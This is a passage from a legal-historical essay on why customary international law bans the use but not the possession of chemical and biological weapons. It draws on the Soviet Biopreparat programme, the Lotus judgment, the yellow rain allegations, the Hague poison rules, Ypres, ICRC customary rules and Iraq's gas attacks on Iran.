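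A ban without inspections did not stop the Soviet Union, which distrusted the United States, from keeping biological weapons. It ratified the BWC in 1975 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government in Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed that the Americans had given up their own biological weapons. Inspections might have convinced them, and might also have exposed the Soviet programme.

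The Soviet programme, however, fits the idea of deterrence badly. An enemy cannot fear retaliation from an arsenal it does not know about, so the weapons could have served only to fight a war, whether in reply or as a first strike. The Soviet Union also claimed no legal right to them. The states that attached reservations to the Geneva Protocol had openly said they might use gas, which makes those reservations useful evidence of *opinio juris*. Soviet officials denied having biological weapons at all, which shows that they were willing to break the BWC but does not support the view that a state may lawfully possess such weapons.

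## The view that custom forms around conduct other states can see

A third explanation of the gap between the two bans is that customary law forms around conduct other states can see. States usually find out when another state's army uses gas, but they often do not know who possesses it, so they have had far more occasions to condemn use than possession. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, could contribute nothing to customary law while other governments did not know about it, because they could not protest against it, copy it or accept it.

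On this view, a customary rule grows out of an exchange between governments. One state acts, others learn of it and either object or let it pass, and the first state then defends what it did, denies it or backs down. Lawyers look for *opinio juris* in what governments say and do at each stage. Under the United Nations commentary on custom, they must look for it among the states in a position to react as well as among those that act, and a state cannot react to conduct it does not know about.

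A gas attack usually starts an exchange between governments. It leaves casualties with characteristic injuries, residue in soil and on shell fragments, and witnesses who may flee abroad and talk to doctors and journalists. The victim's government has good reason to publicise this. Whether the accused government responds or stays silent, it gives some evidence of what it thinks the law is.

A state can store sarin in a bunker that looks like any other ammunition bunker. The ingredients are also hard to identify as weapons material, because many have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, which manufacturers put in ballpoint ink, is also a precursor of mustard gas, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons. A satellite photograph of either kind of plant does not reveal its purpose.

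Secrecy also hides compliance. Suppose two neighbouring countries have similar chemical industries and say nothing about weapons. One government has decided that making nerve gas would be unlawful, while the other has filled a bunker with it. A customary ban on possession would have to rest on restraint like the first government's, but other states cannot tell the two countries apart, so neither the restraint nor the arsenal helps to make law.

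An arsenal that foreign intelligence services have found can count as practice even if the public is unaware of it, because only other states need to know. The explanation therefore covers only stocks that stayed hidden from other governments too.

### Abstention in the Lotus judgment

States' restraint may not create customary law even when every other state can see it. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight people on the Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch. France objected, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ. WorldCourts, an online collection of judgments, reproduces the Court's 1927 decision.

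One of France's arguments was that states had tacitly accepted that only the state whose flag a ship flew could prosecute its crew over a collision. Criminal courts rarely dealt with collisions at sea, and France inferred from this that only flag states ever prosecuted. The Court replied that, even if France had its facts right, they would show only that states had often abstained from prosecuting. It said abstention could create a custom only if states were "conscious of having a duty to abstain".

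The Court then pointed to evidence against the French claim. France had not protested when Italian courts dealt with a collision between the *Ortigia* and the *Oncle-Joseph*, nor had Germany when Belgian courts dealt with one between the *Ekbatana* and the *West-Hinder*. The Court thought both governments would probably have protested if they had really believed the proceedings violated international law. It found no rule that prevented Turkey from prosecuting Demons.

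Most states have never had nerve gas, but a lawyer who infers from this that possession is banned is repeating France's argument. Those states may lack it because it is expensive, they have no use for it or they have never thought about it. A government seldom explains why it doesn't have a weapon that nobody has accused it of having, but an accusation of using gas gives it a reason to state its legal position.

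The Court also held that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot therefore be presumed" (National Security Archive copy of the judgment). If that principle applies to weapons, anyone who says that custom forbids a state's arsenal must prove it, so a lack of evidence favours the state. The principle has less authority than its fame suggests, because the judges split six to six and the president's casting vote decided the case. But it is consistent with what the ICJ later said about armaments in *Nicaragua*, and under the two rulings together, a state that wants its weapons to remain lawful benefits from keeping them secret.

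Secrecy is only one obstacle to a possession ban, since a government can announce its abstention, as the United States and France did with biological weapons. Under the United Nations commentary, legislation is particularly good evidence of *opinio juris* when the government specifies that custom requires it. Nixon presented his decision as a policy choice. Other states could see that the United States was abstaining, but he had not told them that it had a legal duty to.

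### Custom as self-interest

Some scholars explain why visibility matters without relying on legal duty. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), the American law professors Goldsmith and Posner argue that states follow supposed customs out of self-interest, not from a sense of legal or moral obligation. They used simple game theory to examine neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction and prize (the capture of ships and cargo in wartime). They found that most of the supposed rules reflected a coincidence of interest, in which each state did what suited it and the results looked like a rule.

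They attribute some of the remaining cases to a strong state coercing a weak one, and the rest to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two states. In this situation, each state can gain by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, each may refrain from cheating so that the other will too.

None of these case studies concerned chemical weapons, but the reasoning is easy to apply to them. A country with no enemies and no gas will not carry out a gas attack, whether or not other states are watching. But two hostile armies that both have gas may each hold back for fear of the other's reply. This restraint works only if each can tell when the other has cheated. An army soon learns that its soldiers are under gas attack, but may never discover a few hundred extra shells its enemy has hidden.

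This theory explains how states behave, but it makes the law unimportant. Guzman, in *Reputation and International Law*, quotes a claim from Goldsmith and Posner's later book, *The Limits of International Law*, that custom has no "exogenous influence on state behavior". They mean that a customary rule adds nothing to the interests that states already have. If they are right, custom constrains no state on either use or possession, so it makes little sense to ask why it binds every state on use but not on possession.

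Other scholars accept the assumption of self-interest but not this conclusion. Guzman (2006), in a review of the book, agrees that treating states as rational actors is the most promising approach, but argues that a rational state may obey a rule because breaking it would damage its reputation and make other states less willing to trust it. Trachtman and Norman (2005), in *The Customary International Law Game*, model a prisoner's dilemma among many states and find that custom can plausibly affect what they do under certain conditions, including the value of cooperation, the number of states involved and their other relationships. Posner and Goldsmith (2021), in *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, maintain that their book has aged well.

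A state's fear of losing its reputation or provoking retaliation depends on other states seeing its conduct, but that fear is poor evidence of *opinio juris*. Under the *Lotus* rule, a general who withholds gas only because the enemy would reply in kind does nothing to establish a legal duty. The United Nations commentary gives more weight to practice that burdens a state or goes against its clear interests. By that standard, a state that openly destroyed a useful arsenal because it thought the law required this would provide better evidence than one that refrained from an attack because it feared the consequences. Visibility can therefore help make law mainly through the protests, denials and justifications that follow an attack.

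### An illustrative model of detection

A simple calculation shows how visibility could affect whether states obey a ban. Let *g* be what a state gains by breaking the ban, *L* what it loses if other states catch it, and *p* the probability that they do. Obeying brings no gain or loss, while breaking the ban brings *g* − *pL* on average. A state that cares only about this average obeys when *p* is greater than *g*/*L*.

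Suppose *g* is 10 and *L* is 40, so the threshold is 0.25. If the probability of detecting a mass gas attack is 0.9, the expected loss is 36 and the state is better off obeying. If the probability of detecting a hidden store is 0.1, the expected loss is 4 and the state has a net gain of 6 from keeping it. Other states could deter it by raising the penalty above 100, or by keeping the penalty at 40 and sending inspectors who raise the probability of detection above 0.25.

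The example assumes that the gain and the penalty are the same for both acts, which is unlikely. A state that gasses a town will probably face a harsher response than one caught with a few drums of precursor, which would widen the contrast between use and possession. But a desperate government may have so much to gain from an attack that even near-certain detection won't stop it. In the example, it would attack whenever the gain was more than 36.

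The result also depends on how long the store has to stay secret. If other states have a 0.1 chance of finding it each year, the chance that they find it within three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, which is already above the threshold. Within ten years it is about 0.65. These figures do not prove that a state would disarm, because keeping the store also gives it more protection over time. But an arsenal needs guards, chemists and suppliers for as long as it exists, and any of them may talk, so treating possession as almost undetectable makes this explanation look stronger than it is.

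A more basic limitation is that the model concerns whether states obey a rule, not whether the rule exists. Every country forbids bribery, although it usually stays secret. Low detection explains why people break a law, but it does not show that the law doesn't exist. The observability view also requires that states could not have made a customary ban on possession because they could not see one another's arsenals. The history of the largest arsenals is evidence against that claim.

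### Arsenals that other states knew about

The United States openly possessed chemical weapons, and in the early 1980s Congress publicly debated whether to fund new nerve gas munitions. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge its stock until 1987, but Western governments had long taken its existence for granted, so Soviet possession also counted as state practice.

This practice was permissive, and it came from the two largest possessors, whose conduct had to count in forming any customary rule on possession. If they had hidden their weapons, the visible record would have looked more favourable to a ban, but it would have been misleading.

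How far other governments accepted the arsenals is less clear, because many had no particular reason to react. A small country far from any likely battlefield could reasonably ignore a nerve gas depot in Utah. West Germany had more reason to react, since American chemical weapons were stored on its territory, but as an ally it had consented to them. Many governments wanted chemical disarmament and spent years negotiating for it. However, pressing for a new treaty is different from protesting that possession is already illegal, and often suggests that existing law allows it.

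Defenders of the observability view can fairly reply that these facts fit their account of how custom forms. States saw open possession, few called it illegal, and a permissive rule naturally resulted. But with this reply they give up their original explanation of why custom bans use and not possession. Possession was visible enough to make law, and custom left it legal because powerful states wanted to possess the weapons.

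### The yellow rain allegations

Use is also harder to prove than a simple contrast with possession implies. On 13 September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people vomited, bled and died. A laboratory in Minnesota had found trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce, in a leaf and stem sample from Cambodia. The American government accused the Soviet Union of supplying such toxins to its allies in Laos and Vietnam, and of chemical attacks in Afghanistan. The Soviet Union denied the accusations.

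United Nations investigators could not enter Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan, so they interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan. They reported in 1982 that they could not say the allegations were proven but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. Other laboratories, including Britain's at Porton Down, tested further samples and did not find the toxins.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues then proposed that the yellow spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. The spots were full of pollen, and in 1984 the researchers saw bees in Thailand produce the same kind of shower. Many scientists now accept this explanation of the spots, though it does not by itself explain every illness the refugees reported. The American government has never withdrawn the accusation.

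In the model, noticing an attack and proving it are separate steps. If other states have a 0.9 chance of hearing of an attack, but only a 0.2 chance of then proving who did what, the probability of a penalty is 0.18. That is below the threshold of 0.25, so the attacker expects to gain. Proof is much easier when investigators have access to the evidence. In March 1984 Iran let United Nations specialists examine its casualties and an unexploded bomb, and they identified mustard gas. They did not name the attacker, but Iran was at war only with Iraq.

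The yellow rain case is weaker evidence against the claim about how custom forms. In a report to Congress in January 1984, President Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating both the BWC and the customary law that the Geneva Protocol had codified. The Soviet government disputed the facts and did not claim a right to use toxins. Even a false accusation can show what both sides believe the law is, so the dispute supported the ban although the question of whether bees had produced the yellow rain remained unanswered. An accusation of hidden possession can support a ban in the same way if the accuser says that possession is illegal for every state. During the Cold War the United States could hardly say that about chemical weapons, because it had thousands of tonnes of them.

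### Whether visibility causes the difference

Most international lawyers regard the customary ban on using biological weapons as no less universal than the ban on using chemical ones. Yet a government that spreads a disease can blame nature, and investigators may need years to show otherwise. If visibility were the main cause of these bans, the biological one should be weaker, but the lawyers' view does not seem to depend on how easily anyone could detect a breach.

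The bombing of cities is a more direct test, because it is at least as visible as a gas attack. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds that states generally followed the chemical weapons treaties in the twentieth century, while limits on attacking civilians generally failed. Paust (1983), in *Controlling Prohibited Weapons and the Illegal Use of Permitted Weapons*, argues that the customary ban on direct attacks on civilians partly lapsed between the First World War and the 1950s, then recovered and became a fundamental rule. The bombing was visible throughout the lapse. States can protest violations they see, but they can also see that other states are all committing the same violations.

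Courts also depend less on visible conduct than the theory of custom implies. Merkouris, Kammerhofer and Arajärvi (2022), in *The Practice of Customary International Law Across Various Fora*, note that the practice of many states is unavailable or unreported, and that no court can examine the practice of nearly 200 states for every rule. Judges therefore take shortcuts, such as relying on written texts or earlier ICJ statements. In a dispute between Germany and Italy over state immunity, the ICJ gave considerable weight to two conventions, although neither was in force between the parties. A court that treated the CWC this way could find a customary ban on possession without knowing which states held chemical weapons, though its judgment would be open to criticism.

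The evidence suggests that visibility strengthened the difference between the two bans but did not create it. Gas casualties repeatedly gave governments occasion to condemn the use of gas, whereas governments could not condemn stockpiles they had not discovered. But even if every stockpile had been visible, a general ban on possession would have been blocked because the states that had these weapons openly relied on them.

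Visibility probably matters more now that the large declared arsenals are gone, because what remains is mostly what governments deny or conceal, such as the munitions Syria kept back from inspectors. If a state outside the CWC secretly destroyed its last nerve gas because it had concluded that custom required it, the destruction would add nothing to a customary ban on possession until the state disclosed it.

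## Whether poison was forbidden to all states before 1925

The Baxter paradox does not arise for gas if every state already had a duty not to use it when governments signed the Geneva Protocol in June 1925. Lawyers disagree about whether that duty existed. Most accept that European states had long treated poison as unlawful in war, so the dispute is largely about whether chlorine gas counts as poison.

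### Poison from Gentili to the Hague Regulations

The Manusmriti, a Hindu legal code more than 2,000 years old, contains the earliest recorded ban, according to *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*. Muslim and Christian authorities later developed similar rules. These codes did not bind the enemy, and the religious ones protected only members of the same faith.

From the late sixteenth century, European jurists described a rule between nations against poison. SIPRI reports that Alberico Gentili, an Italian who taught at Oxford, listed nineteen reasons against it in 1589. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), Grotius held that the law of nations forbids killing with poison and poisoning weapons or water, but allows an army to pollute water in other ways, such as by throwing in corpses. He thought the ban came from an agreement among nations, or at least among the better ones.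 Natural reason alone did not condemn poison, in his view, because a man who may be killed may be killed by any means.

The Swiss jurist Vattel, in *The Law of Nations* (1758), admitted that writers disagreed about whether the manner of killing mattered. He condemned secret poisoning because even a just ruler could not guard against it. He accepted that poisoned weapons involved no treachery, but objected that they killed men whose wounds had already put them out of the fight, and that the enemy would soon copy them, so neither side would gain. Vattel found even wider agreement against poisoning wells. Some writers said this was because it endangered innocent people, but he thought that could not be the true reason, because navies fired on enemy ships with neutral passengers aboard.

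Governments put parts of the rule in writing. At Strasbourg in 1675, France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets. A promise between two enemies is weak evidence of what other states owed, and it may even suggest that the two did not trust the general rule to protect them. In 1863, during the Civil War, the American government issued its armies the Lieber Code, which described poison, whether in wells, food or weapons, as "wholly excluded from modern warfare". The code was an order to one country's soldiers, but it presented the ban as existing law, so it is good evidence of American *opinio juris*.

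Fifteen European states met in Brussels in 1874 and drafted a declaration that forbade "poison or poisoned weapons", but no government ratified it. The Hague conference of 1899 adopted the phrase without discussion as Article 23(a) of its regulations on land warfare, and the conference of 1907 kept it. The United States ratified the 1899 treaty after the Senate approved it in March 1902, according to the official text of the *Convention between the United States of America and Certain Powers*.

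The lack of debate suggests that the delegates thought they were restating an old rule. But the Hague land-war conventions applied only when every belligerent was a party, and SIPRI concedes that in 1925 lawyers did not generally regard the 1907 convention's rules as customary. The poison ban has a better claim to being customary than most of those rules because it is much older. Its geographical reach is less certain, because Vattel and the drafters of the later treaties wrote of "civilized" nations, a term that Europeans of the time often denied to the peoples they were colonising.

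### Why jurists singled out poison

Jurists had to explain why poison was worse than swords and cannon, which also killed people. Grotius suspected that kings had started the ban, because guards could protect a king from weapons better than from poison. Vattel likewise warned men in high command that their own safety depended on the ban. SIPRI connects its revival in Europe between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries with the security needs of princes and commanders, the use of mercenary armies, and the idea that force should decide a war.

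The political scientist Richard Price developed this kind of explanation in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argued that the cruelty of poison cannot explain the ban by itself, since armies came to accept other weapons that were just as cruel. Poison was known as the weapon of the weak, and particularly of women, because a servant or a wife could use it to kill a much stronger man. If it became an ordinary weapon, military strength would no longer decide who ruled, so condemning it as treacherous and uncivilised suited people who were good at open fighting. On this account, the taboo arose from particular historical circumstances, and governments could later apply it to gas.

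The crossbow and the musket also let common soldiers kill knights, yet both became ordinary weapons, so a threat to the social order is not enough to produce a lasting ban. Price's defenders can answer that poison also works in secret, whereas a musketeer has to face his enemy, but that answer attributes much of the ban to the treachery the old jurists complained of.

There is also a simpler military explanation, which is that before industrial chemistry an army could seldom deliver poison in useful quantities, so commanders gave up little by renouncing it. This fits the timing well, because large-scale restraint ended once factories could fill thousands of cylinders with chlorine. But it does not explain why governments then looked for legal excuses for gas and not for machine guns. Price's taboo does, so the two explanations probably work best together.

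### The gas declaration of 1899

Governments first made a treaty about gas at The Hague in 1899, before any army was using gas shells. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC text), the parties agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

The declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another, and it stopped binding any of them if a non-party joined the war. Read literally, it lapsed in the First World War by April 1917 at the latest, when the United States, a non-party, entered. These limits are only weak evidence that the delegates were making a bargain rather than recording a universal duty, because the convention containing the much older poison ban had similar ones.

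The American refusal to join is more revealing, because it suggests that the United States did not think the ban on poison already covered gas. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval delegate, argued that people had always denounced new weapons as barbaric, and that gas might be decisive without causing needless suffering. He thought it illogical to object to suffocating men with gas when a navy could torpedo a ship at night and drown hundreds of sailors. His government then accepted the ban on poison but not the ban on gas shells, a refusal that would have gained it no freedom if the poison ban already covered gas. Britain also hesitated, and joined only on 30 August 1907, according to diplomatic notes in the British foreign ministry's treaty series (FCDO, 1907).

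Some earlier British officials, however, did think that the law of poison extended to gas. SIPRI describes a British committee that in 1846 rejected Admiral Cochrane's plan to drive troops out of fortresses with sulphur dioxide, because it would not accord with the rules of warfare. During the Crimean War, the British War Department opposed firing shells of cacodyl cyanide, an arsenic compound, at Russian ships because it would be like poisoning the enemy's water. Lyon Playfair, the chemist who proposed the shells, saw no sense in this objection when armies were free to fire molten metal. Both decisions came from one government, which kept Cochrane's plan secret, so they add little to customary law.

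### Cylinders at Ypres

On 22 April 1915 German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine from some 6,000 cylinders along seven kilometres of front north of Ypres, in Belgium, as Zanders recounts. The wind carried it towards the French lines. Germany, France and Britain had all joined the 1899 declaration and had all researched chemical weapons before the war, according to Jones (2015) in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*. The research broke neither the declaration nor Article 23(a), because both forbade only use.

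Germany argued that the 1899 Hague declaration banned only gas shells. The wording supports this, since it covers projectiles, and a gas cylinder that stays in a trench is not one. It also covers only projectiles whose "sole" object is to spread gas. The shells that German guns fired at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 combined an irritant powder with shrapnel, so they were not covered. Critics could fairly say that the cylinders and these shells both defeated the purpose of the declaration, but a treaty drafted around one means of delivery is a poor basis for a general ban on gas.

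Article 23(a) has no such gap, because it forbids poison however an army delivers it. After Ypres, the argument therefore turned to what "poison" meant. In *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law*, the legal historian Vec (2021) traces how governments and jurists drew on the centuries-old rule, and how political interests, military necessity and ethics led them to interpret it differently.

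In ordinary language, a poison is a substance that can kill people or damage their health, and chlorine can do both. Some lawyers nevertheless argued that the ban on poison did not cover it. Josef Kunz suggested that poison is banned because it is treacherous, so an army may use gas openly. SIPRI answers that the Hague Regulations deal with poison and treachery in separate paragraphs, and that the ban also covers open poisoning. Under the British military manual, for instance, an army may not poison a well even if it posts a notice warning the enemy. Other lawyers would limit the ban to poisons known in 1907, which is unconvincing because the article bans poison as a category and does not list substances.

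A better argument is that the drafters had in mind marginal practices such as poisoning arrows and fouling wells, not a weapon that artillery and engineers would use on a wide front. SIPRI thinks this is probably correct as history but does not settle the law, because states could later apply the old rule to the new weapon. That reply is sound, but if states had to extend the rule to gas, the ban on gas dates only from that extension.

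There is evidence that states had begun to extend the ban on poison to gas by 1918. In February, the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to the belligerents to stop using gas. In March, military representatives of the United States, France, Britain, Belgium, Italy and Portugal told the Committee that they considered toxic and asphyxiating gases to fall under the ban on poison and the ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury. The United States' agreement is especially useful evidence because it had refused to join the gas declaration. But the statement is hard to take entirely at face value, because these countries were on the side using gas against Germany and had an obvious interest in portraying Germany as the first lawbreaker.

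Both sides in the First World War claimed that their own gas attacks were reprisals. Roos writes for History.com that the British commander Sir John French condemned the German attack as barbaric but soon changed his position. By claiming reprisal, both sides conceded that first use was illegal. This does not establish that the ban was customary, because the main belligerents had all joined the Hague treaties and could have had those in mind.

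The rule against superfluous injury gave opponents of gas only limited help. Britain officially counted 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom at most 6,062 died, about 3 per cent. An American article of 1935 put deaths among US gas casualties at 2 per cent, against 24 per cent for soldiers hit by bullets or shrapnel. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* explains how advocates used such figures to present gas as humane, although the official totals omitted whole categories of victims. The figures also left out the effects of gas on survivors. But the law had long treated disabling soldiers as the legitimate aim, so a weapon that disabled far more soldiers than it killed was not obviously needlessly cruel. The ban on poison avoids this argument because it does not require anyone to compare injuries.

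### "Being prohibited"

Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany and the Allies signed in June 1919, treats use and supply separately, much as later law separates use from possession. In one sentence, it describes the use of poisonous gases and similar materials as "being prohibited" and forbids Germany to manufacture or import them. The wording presupposes an existing ban on use, without specifying whether it comes from the Hague treaties or from custom. The treaties with Austria, Bulgaria and Hungary repeated this wording, while the victors kept their own gas factories.

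The drafters therefore treated the use of gas as already unlawful, but treated the ban on manufacture as a measure against a defeated enemy. The opening words are weak evidence of custom because the victors wrote them into a treaty that Germany had little choice but to sign. Some victors also did not act as if gas were prohibited everywhere. The Trench records that Britain used a new gas weapon, the M-device, against the Bolsheviks in Russia that same year. Spain, neutral in the war, dropped mustard gas on rebels in Morocco from the mid-1920s.

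American diplomats took up the Versailles wording again at the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922. A subcommittee of experts reported on 6 January 1922 that a ban on using gas against cities was feasible, but that its use against enemy forces could not be limited. The American experts firmly supported unrestricted use. They also concluded that nobody could prohibit research or control manufacture, since several war gases had growing peacetime uses. Other American advisers disagreed about use. The navy's General Board wanted a complete ban, and the delegation's advisory committee classed gas with poisoned wells and deliberately spread disease.

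Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, overrode the experts on the day they reported by proposing a text based on Article 171. It became Article V of a treaty between the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The five states declared that civilised opinion had "justly condemned" gas and that earlier treaties had prohibited it. They agreed to be bound "as between themselves" so that the ban "shall be universally accepted" as international law. The phrase "shall be universally accepted" could mean that an existing universal ban needed confirming, or that no such ban existed yet. The Canadian delegate, Sir Robert Borden, held that the article only reaffirmed existing law, and doubted that it would stop any country from preparing for gas warfare in peacetime. The treaty never came into force because France objected to its submarine rules and did not ratify it.

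In February 1923 five Central American states declared the use of gas in war "contrary to humanitarian principles and to international law", and promised not to use it. Their convention took effect in November 1924, but only in their own region.

### An old ban or a later addition

Those who argue that an old customary ban existed can rely on these texts and on what governments thought in 1925. SIPRI cites a study by the Swedish lawyer Hans Blix, who read the records of the conference that drafted the Geneva Protocol and concluded that most delegates felt they were largely confirming an existing prohibition. The Swiss delegate said so, and the Dutch and Colombian delegations agreed with him, though not everyone did. The Protocol's wording also fits this view, since its parties "accept" a prohibition that earlier treaties had declared.

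In 1925 the ban on poison was still in force among the parties to the Hague conventions, and six countries had stated in 1918 that it covered gas. The claim in an essay on The Trench that nothing constrained chemical warfare that year is therefore too strong. The essay's reasoning is that the 1899 declaration was defunct and no universal treaty had replaced it.

The more persuasive reading is that an old and fairly well-established ban on poison existed before 1915, and that governments extended it to gas during and after the war. This reading explains why they drafted a separate declaration on gas in 1899, why the United States could accept the ban on poison but refuse the declaration, and why condemnations of gas became so much more frequent after Ypres. It is harder to tell how far the process had gone by June 1925. Governments had condemned gas as unlawful in several treaties, but four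 years of almost daily gas attacks, followed by further use in Russia and Morocco, are poor evidence that states generally refrained from using it. Many states also attached reservations to the Protocol that kept a right to reply with gas.

The ban on biological weapons may be older than the Protocol's wording suggests. The Protocol's parties agreed to "extend" the prohibition to bacteriological warfare, which implies that the earlier ban did not cover disease. But the delegates at Brussels in 1874 had meant "poison" to include spreading disease, a German army manual of 1902 listed contagious disease among forbidden poisons, and under the American army manual of 1914, Article 23(a) also covered spreading disease. There was also much less state practice contradicting a ban on germ warfare than a ban on gas, because no army had used germs on anything like the same scale.

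## Whether the ban on using chemical and biological weapons binds every state today

Lawyers who want to show that a state outside the treaties may not use gas today usually start with a 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which lists 161 rules as customary. Henckaerts (2005), in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, explains that the Red Cross undertook the 2005 study because custom binds states outside the treaties and could supply rules for civil wars, which the treaties barely cover.

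Five of the 161 rules concern poison, germs and chemicals. Rule 72 forbids poison and poisoned weapons, and *Poison*, an entry in the ICRC's online casebook, traces it to Article 23(a) of the Hague Regulations. Rule 73 forbids the use of biological weapons and Rule 74 the use of chemical weapons. Rule 75 forbids riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, but does not stop the police from using them on crowds. Rule 76 forbids herbicides as a method of warfare only if the herbicide amounts to a chemical or biological weapon, if the plants are not a military objective, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive, or if the damage to the environment would be widespread, long-term and severe.

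None of the five rules deals with possession. In the annex *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, Henckaerts marks whether each rule applies in wars between states, in civil wars or in both, and adds "arguably" where practice in civil wars is more limited. All five are marked as applying in both, without "arguably". The ICRC's *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* applies Rule 74 to armed groups and to states outside the treaty.

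### How the study's authors built Rule 74

The study began with the treaties and then drew on military manuals, national laws, official statements, United Nations resolutions, court decisions and reactions to reported attacks. It found thirteen states that had joined neither the Geneva Protocol nor the CWC. At least three of these had called the use of chemical weapons unlawful, denied having any, or supported eliminating them. It also found that most accusations since the 1930s had been denied or lacked proof, and that other states had widely condemned the few confirmed attacks.

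This material varies greatly in value. When a CWC party's manual tells soldiers not to use gas, it may only be restating the treaty, which is the Baxter paradox again. A manual is more useful if it specifies who has the duty. The US Navy's 1995 handbook for commanders described the ban on first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons as customary law that binds all nations, whether or not they have joined the Protocol. The United States had not yet ratified the CWC and still had a large chemical arsenal, so neither a treaty duty nor a lack of chemical weapons explains the navy's view.

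While the United States was still outside the Protocol, the US Army's 1956 field manual stated that no treaty in force restricted American use of gas or germs and that the Protocol did not bind the country. Bunn quotes this passage in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, then asks whether other states had accepted the Protocol's principles so widely that those principles bound the United States anyway. The manual left that question open. Because denying a treaty duty is not the same as objecting to a customary one, the passage would have been a poor basis for claiming the status of a persistent objector.

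Some of the study's entries have almost no value as evidence. Lorenzat (2017), in *The Current State of Customary International Law*, cites one from 1980 in which an unnamed state condemned another unnamed state for using an unspecified chemical weapon. She also complains that Rule 74 neither defines a chemical weapon nor lists agents, which leaves its scope unclear in borderline cases, though nobody doubts that it covers sarin.

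The biological rule has a narrower basis. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Biological Weapons (Rule 73)*, rest it mainly on the Geneva Protocol and the BWC. They count 37 states that reserved a right to retaliate when they joined the Protocol, while the Nixon administration had counted 39. Of the 37, 17 had withdrawn the reservation and 18 of the other 20 had joined the BWC. That left only Angola and Israel with reservations that no later treaty had superseded, and Angola has since joined the BWC.

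Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck argue that the ban on using biological weapons covers civil wars because states have tried for decades to eliminate these weapons, and so must believe that nobody should use them in any circumstances. This argument is weak, because a government can want to eliminate a weapon without thinking that the law already forbids using it. If the argument did work, it would also come close to proving a customary ban on possession. The ban on use in civil wars has better support than this argument gives it, since no government seems to have claimed a right to spread disease among rebels.

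### The General Assembly vote of 1969

On 16 December 1969 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2603 A by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. The resolution declared it contrary to "the generally recognized rules of international law" embodied in the Geneva Protocol to use, in international armed conflicts, any chemical agent for its direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants, or any biological agent intended to cause disease.

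The General Assembly cannot make law for its members, but a vote can show what they think the law is. This vote is useful evidence because members described existing rules rather than only calling for new ones. The UN had 126 members and the Protocol only about 84 parties, so some of the support probably came from governments that the Protocol did not bind.

The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against the resolution. Its broad wording would have made the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam illegal, and Australian troops were fighting beside the Americans there. Nixon had renounced the first use of nerve gas three weeks earlier, so the vote was not a defence of it. Even so, a third of the states that took part in the vote did not support the resolution, including the United States, the largest Western chemical power. The resolution is therefore good evidence of a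 general ban on lethal gas in wars between states, but poor evidence that the ban covered tear gas or defoliants. It is no evidence of a ban in civil wars, which the drafters left out.

The disagreement about tear gas outlasted the Vietnam War. In April 1975, as the United States joined the Protocol, President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of riot-control agents in war but made an exception for defensive uses that save lives. His examples included controlling rioting prisoners of war and dispersing attackers sheltering behind civilians. The CWC later prohibited riot-control agents as a method of warfare, but a state outside the CWC could point to the long American resistance as evidence that no general rule had formed. The case that Rule 75 binds such a state is therefore weaker than the case for Rule 74. The many conditions in Rule 76 reflect a similar lack of agreement about herbicides.

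### Iraq's gas attacks on Iran

Iraq used gas against Iranian forces from 1983 until the war ended in August 1988. The UN Security Council did not name Iraq as responsible until March 1986, when the Council's president, speaking for its members, condemned Iraqi forces for violating the Geneva Protocol. In resolution 612 of 9 May 1988, the Council unanimously condemned the continued use of chemical weapons and told both sides to refrain from it "in accordance with their obligations under the Geneva Protocol". It repeated the condemnation in resolution 620 that August. It never imposed sanctions on Iraq for the gas attacks, and several of its members preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one.

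These condemnations are weaker evidence of custom than their strong language suggests. Iraq and Iran had both joined the Protocol, so the Council could hold them to it without deciding whether non-parties were also bound. The lack of sanctions reflects a failure of enforcement rather than acceptance of gas, because the Council's members called the attacks illegal even though they did little about them.

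After years of denials, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted in July 1988 that Iraq had used gas, but he said that Iran had used it first. The defence minister, Adnan Kheirullah, said that Iraq believed in the general rule against poison gas but that "for every rule there is an exception", a remark quoted at the start of *Controlling the Proliferation of Chemical Weapons*, an American law review article. Kheirullah did not define his exception in that remark, and a government that can invent one whenever it is losing a battle has not accepted much of a restriction. Iraq's defence still confirms the rule under *Nicaragua*, because Kheirullah appealed to an exception and did not claim that gas was a weapon like any other.

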